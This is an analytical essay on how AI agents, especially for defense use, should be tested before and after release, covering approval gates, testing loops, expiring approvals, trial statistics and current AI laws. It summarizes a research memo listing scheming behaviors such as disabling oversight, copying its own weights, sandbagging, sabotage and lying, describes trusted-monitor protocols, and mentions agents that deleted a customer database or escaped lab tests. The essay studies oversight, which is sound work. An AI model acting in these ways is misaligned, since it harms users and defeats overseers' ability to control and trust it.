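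The main objection is that an AI system's data, sensors and software keep changing after the initial production decision, when operational testing traditionally takes place. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, concludes that rigid testing tied to program milestones "will be unsuccessful" for AI in a changing environment.

The board saw a similar problem with conventional software for Air Operations Centers, where commanders direct air campaigns. The programmers had built both kinds of testing into their frequent updates and could have delivered new features much faster than the formal reviews allowed.

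A gate can also let a bad system through if the developer is allowed to keep trying. Suppose each unfit version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits ten unfit versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A test plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least require the developer to report them all.

### The loop in Apollo Research's memo

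Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research describe a loop in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (October 2025). They wrote the paper for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which the government had told, in its AI Action Plan, to revise their guidance on AI.

Existing guidance requires AI systems to be *reliable*, meaning that they dependably do what their designers intended and avoid undesirable behavior. They must also be *governable*, meaning that people can switch them off if they misbehave. A scheming model could fail both requirements by hiding its goals while appearing reliable and by resisting shutdown.

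Pistillo and Stix concede that no test can prove a model will behave as intended. They compare their tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. The tests should cover at least eight behaviors:

- disabling oversight
- copying the model's own weights to another computer
- deliberately performing badly on a test
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly reporting information to others
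- gaming a score
- covertly gaining access to restricted tools
- lying about facts, including the model's own actions

The memo also recommends testing the safeguards that would limit the damage if a scheming model went undetected.

Developmental testers first look for scheming in a controlled environment. A model moves on to operational testing only if it does well enough there. Operational testers then repeat the evaluations under realistic conditions. They begin with low-stakes work such as document automation, with few permissions and no classified information, and raise the stakes gradually. If the model does something worrying, they "remand" the behavior to developmental testing.

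Pistillo and Stix describe one possible arrangement, in which a weaker but trusted model monitors the new model's output. When the monitor flags something suspicious, testers save the session and stop it from continuing in real use. They then run thousands of simulations from that point to see what the new model might have done next.

This is the best argument for a loop. Real use produces situations that testers might not have thought of, and testers can then repeat them safely in the laboratory. With a saved copy of the PocketOS session, for example, testers could have rerun the deletion many times to look for its cause.

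**Acceptable failure rates.** Agencies should decide before testing how much scheming they would accept, and write the limits into the test and evaluation master plan. The memo's sample limit sets the maximum number of times testers may find a behavior, such as covert whistleblowing, in a stated number of tests and hours of work. The plan would also state the testers' experience, resources and access to the model, because an agency could otherwise meet its limit by testing less thoroughly.

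The limits also depend on how the failure arose. An agency might tolerate some scheming when testers gave the model a harmful goal and strongly pushed it to pursue that goal, but find the same behavior unacceptable in a model that developed such a goal by itself. For uses such as warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero.

No finite test can show that a failure rate is zero, so a plan that sets the limit at zero should state how many trials without a failure it requires.

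Pistillo and Stix propose a spectrum, rather than strict thresholds, for identifying clearly intolerable results, because evaluators can't yet say precisely how much scheming is too much. This is realistic, but it weakens the purpose of setting limits beforehand, which is to bind people who may later want to read the results favorably. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring anyone who approves a result in the uncertain range to explain why in writing.

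The memo also suggests that agencies could act before new guidance arrives by using prototype agreements like those the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025. Agencies could write acceptable failure rates into such agreements and award the follow-on production contract only if the model meets them. Bad test results would then have direct consequences, which they often lacked in defense programs.

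Apollo runs scheming evaluations, so it could gain work if agencies followed its advice. The memo also reports no trial of the full sequence and acknowledges that realistic traps are hard to build for a model that may recognize them.

**Using up the secret tests.** A loop also uses up the secret test data that the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI requires, a difficulty the memo doesn't address. Once testers send a failure back, the developers know about that scenario and may fix it without fixing the underlying behavior. Testers then need new scenarios that could provoke the same fault. The manual allows the independent data to grow over time but doesn't require it. Growth would help if testers replaced the cases they had revealed with new ones.

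### Continuous testing

The Defense Science Board proposed testing that begins before a formal acquisition program and continues through training and use. How much of this testing people can do themselves depends on how quickly the system must change.

| System | Time available for an update | Testers' role |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recognizes major enemy weapons | Long, because the weapons change slowly | Check each update themselves |
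| Equipment to counter improvised bombs | Days or hours | Review the results of automated tests |
| Electronic warfare that adapts during a fight | Too short for people to react | Test the limits on the system's inputs and outputs beforehand |

A chatbot that gets an update every few weeks resembles the first two cases. An agent whose memory changes during a task is closer to the third, because nobody can review every new state before the agent acts on it.

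The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Aircraft testers can measure performance at two speeds and estimate it at the speeds in between, except near known trouble spots such as the speed of sound. With machine learning, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and testers have no theory for predicting where this will happen.

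The guidebook therefore separates average performance from worst-case performance. Standard statistical designs may be enough to measure the average, but finding the worst cases requires *adversarial search*, in which testers use each result to help choose a harder test next. Testers must repeat both kinds of test if the system keeps learning.

After fielding, a conventional program may cut its test team and close test facilities. The guidebook advises AI programs to keep and fund both, since they will need them to detect and correct changes in the system's behavior.

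The Department of Defense's manual likewise extends operational testing into a system's years of service. It requires testers to detect changes in incoming data promptly and to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong.

The manual excludes generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train agents by rewarding a model for successful actions. A modern coding agent would usually fall under both exclusions. The guidebook discusses reinforcement learning but leaves the testing of generative AI mostly to later editions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer guide to AI testing between February 27, 2025, and April 8, 2026.

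Meanwhile, the department launched Agent Network in June 2026. Richard and colleagues describe it as a program in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its two main AI testing documents contain few procedures for applying these to generative agents.

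The Pentagon mostly accepts GAO's preference for early and repeated tests. It agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's 2025 report on weapons testing, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO official Shelby Oakley said that the department had identified a need for new or revised policies in its own modernization plans.

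### When approval should expire

Richard and colleagues call the decision to field an agent "a continuing act". They want the evidence behind an approval to have defined expiry conditions, and someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They don't recommend a particular period.

Their proposals suggest several reasons for an approval to end:

- **Time passes.** The evidence is valid only for a set period.
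- **The developer changes the system.** A set of rules determines which earlier results still apply. A plan can also approve a limited range of changes in advance, as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration allows for some medical devices.
- **A team gets a new member.** Adding an agent reopens the approval of the whole team, even if the new agent passed its own tests.
- **Behavior changes.** A measured change leads to a new review, even if the software version is the same. Richard and colleagues take this idea from aviation and nuclear power.

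The last condition would catch changes that the others miss, but it is the hardest to define. Richard and colleagues identify the amount and kind of change that should trigger a new review as a primary unresolved issue.

A monitor can also miss slow changes if it compares each week only with the one before. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises by 5 percent each week, and the monitor raises an alarm only after a 10 percent weekly increase. It will raise no alarm all year, while the failure rate grows to about 12.6 times its original level (1.05⁵²). Comparing the agent with a fixed reference, such as a frozen copy from the original test, would reveal the increase.

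Expiry also needs an automatic consequence. If a hospital depends on an agent, officials may renew its approval simply because switching it off would be disruptive. A default less drastic than switching it off would be easier to enforce. For example, an agent with an expired approval could still read files and suggest changes, but not delete anything or use passwords.

Someone specific must have the authority to impose that default. Four companies shared responsibility for the system that deleted PocketOS's database. In a similar arrangement, the model's developer could be responsible for evidence about the model, and the customer could be responsible for the permissions it grants. Without such a division, each company might assume that another was checking.

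### Speed, cost and independence

Continuous testing can speed up individual updates, since a small update may no longer have to wait for a major review. But the program as a whole may run more tests for more years, and the Department of Defense, in its guidebook, expects the broader evaluation of AI systems to increase cost and affect schedules.

The larger concern is that testers who work beside developers for years may lose their independence. The Defense Science Board considered two ways to merge oversight of developmental and operational testing. One would create a single test director under the Secretary of Defense, and the other would move operational testing under the department's head of research and engineering.

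The board rejected both because it thought neither was likely to make testing faster or more efficient, and both would sacrifice the independence of operational testing. Developmental testers need to work closely with engineers, while operational testers evaluate the result. The board wanted the two groups to share data throughout a system's life but stay in separate offices.

This judgment was based on briefings and discussion, not a measured comparison. Officials from the two existing offices, who had an interest in the current structure, advised the task force, and one served as its executive secretary. The board's reasoning is still persuasive, because a tester who recommended a repair has a personal reason to find that it worked.

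An AI company could apply the same principle without keeping testers away from its work. Developers can share their records, failed runs and known problems with independent testers at any time. The testers can report a dangerous fault immediately, but they should keep their remaining scenarios secret until they have reached a verdict. People who helped repair a model should not grade the repaired version.

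| | Gate | Loop | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best protection against | Exposing users to faults that cheaper tests can find | Failures that begin in real use and need many repetitions to understand | Old results that no longer describe the system |
| Speed | Slow for every major release | Slow when failures are common | Fast for small updates |
| Cost | Mostly before release | Rises with the number of failures | Continues while the system is in service |
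| Risk to independence | Low, if developers don't choose the operational testers | Moderate, because developers learn about the tests | High, because testers and developers work together for years |

For agents, the strongest arrangement combines all three. A gate makes sense whenever an agent is about to gain new users or permissions. Failures that occur after the gate should be taken back to the laboratory, and every approval should expire.

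### A coding agent in four stages

Suppose a company has built an agent that repairs customers' software. The company defines a serious failure as an unauthorized action that destroys data or can't be undone. Before full release, it wants 95 percent confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

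| Stage | Tester | Sample | Stopping rule | Evidence passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The developer, plus outsiders with secret scenarios | 3,000 difficult invented tasks | Stop at once if the agent escapes or tampers with monitoring; retrain it if it exceeds the planned failure rate | The exact configuration, every failed run and the graders' error rates |
| Replay of past traffic | The developer, using sessions and graders that an outsider has approved | 300,000 past coding sessions | Return to the laboratory after one confirmed serious failure | Forecasts for each type of task, and a list of tools the simulation could not copy |
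| Limited release | An independent evaluator, with ordinary users | 300,000 real tasks | Pause after one confirmed serious failure | Failure rates in use, their difference from the forecasts, and saved sessions |
| Full release | The developer monitors, and the independent evaluator checks its work | All tasks, about 1 million a day | Remove risky permissions if failures pass a daily limit or the approval expires | Incident records and an updated usage profile |

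In the laboratory tests, the testers chose tasks that tempt the agent to misbehave. If none of the 3,000 runs fails, the failure rate on such tasks is probably below one in 1,000, but this is not an estimate for ordinary use. The results mainly help developers find faults and decide whether the agent is safe enough for the next stage.

The replay's requirement of 300,000 clean trials is strict. An agent that fails once in a million tasks is ten times better than the target, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in the replay. The common defense convention instead favors the weapon when the evidence is inconclusive.

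If the company wants to continue after a single failure, it would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. But if it decides to extend the test only after seeing that failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent. The plan should therefore set the rules for any extension in advance.

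The sessions also have to be independent. If they come in groups of 25, each from a single customer, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, then 300,000 sessions provide only as much information as about 88,000 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to 3.4 failures in 100,000.

Current agents may be far from this target. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for severe misbehavior about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a replay of 300,000 sessions would produce about 188 flags. Some of the flagged actions probably don't meet this example's narrower definition, but a company with similar results could not claim to have met the target.

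For the limited release, the independent evaluator chooses 2,000 programmers from ordinary companies, including some with messy systems and little experience of agents. For the first two weeks, the agent works only on copies of their code. It then receives the permissions planned for full release, with a delay on deletions so that people can reverse them.

If each programmer gives the agent five tasks a day, it completes 10,000 a day and reaches 300,000 in 30 days. Tasks from the first two weeks don't count, because the agent had fewer permissions then. The replayed sessions don't count either, because the simulated tools may have behaved differently from real ones.

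If the agent's true failure rate were much worse, at one in 10,000, there would be a 95 percent chance of a serious failure in the first three days. Testers would then pause the release, save the session and rerun it in the laboratory, as Pistillo and Stix suggest.

The limited release would take more than six weeks, compared with the few days OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra. A company could finish sooner with more users, but it would expose more people to an agent it had not yet approved.

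At full release, with 1 million tasks a day, a rate of one serious failure per 100,000 tasks means ten serious failures a day. The official who approves the release should see this daily number as well as the rate, because it may justify keeping the delay on deletions permanently.

The company could set its alarm at 20 failures in one day. If the agent fails at exactly the permitted rate, a false alarm would occur about once every 290 days. If the rate tripled, the alarm would have about a 98 percent chance of going off on the first day. These figures assume that monitoring catches every failure, so the independent evaluator should regularly insert known failures to check what the monitor misses.

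In this example, approval lasts six months. It ends sooner if the company changes the model, gives it a new tool or finds that the alarm limit has been exceeded. When the approval ends, the agent automatically loses permission to delete data and use passwords until a named official renews it.

### What evidence the law requires

Current AI laws mostly require companies to describe their safety procedures and report serious incidents. They contain little that resembles the limited release in this example.

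| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
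| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers' model evaluations, incident reports, and tests by the European Commission if it chooses |

California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Registration is already open.

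SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion makes sense for a laboratory test of scheming, since developers might otherwise avoid difficult tests.

The California law also requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). But an auditor doesn't have to test a model or observe its users to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

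The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

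A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how companies can comply. It calls for independent outside evaluations in many cases and for monitoring after release. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This comes closest to an expiry rule, although an outdated report doesn't automatically end a model's approval.

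The Act may not cover the most dangerous tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for "testing in real world conditions". Some lawyers argue that the exemption applies to the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

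Both readings are plausible. The companies designed these as laboratory tests, and an accidental escape differs from a planned trial in the real world. But the agents reached real computers belonging to other people. If the exemption covers such cases, a company's legal duties depend on what it meant to test, even when outsiders suffer the consequences. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

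**Bills in Congress.** No federal law yet requires tests of frontier models before release. The news site Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had passed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a gate by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model.
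- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could support continuous testing by outsiders, and might also cover internal use before release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that a coding agent deletes customers' data once in 10,000 tasks would probably not meet that standard.

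The company in the example could comply with the three state laws without letting an independent evaluator observe any ordinary users. It could publish its framework, report serious incidents and, from 2028, pass an audit in Illinois. A regulator that wanted evidence from real use could require a limited release with an outside evaluator and make approval for full release depend on the result.
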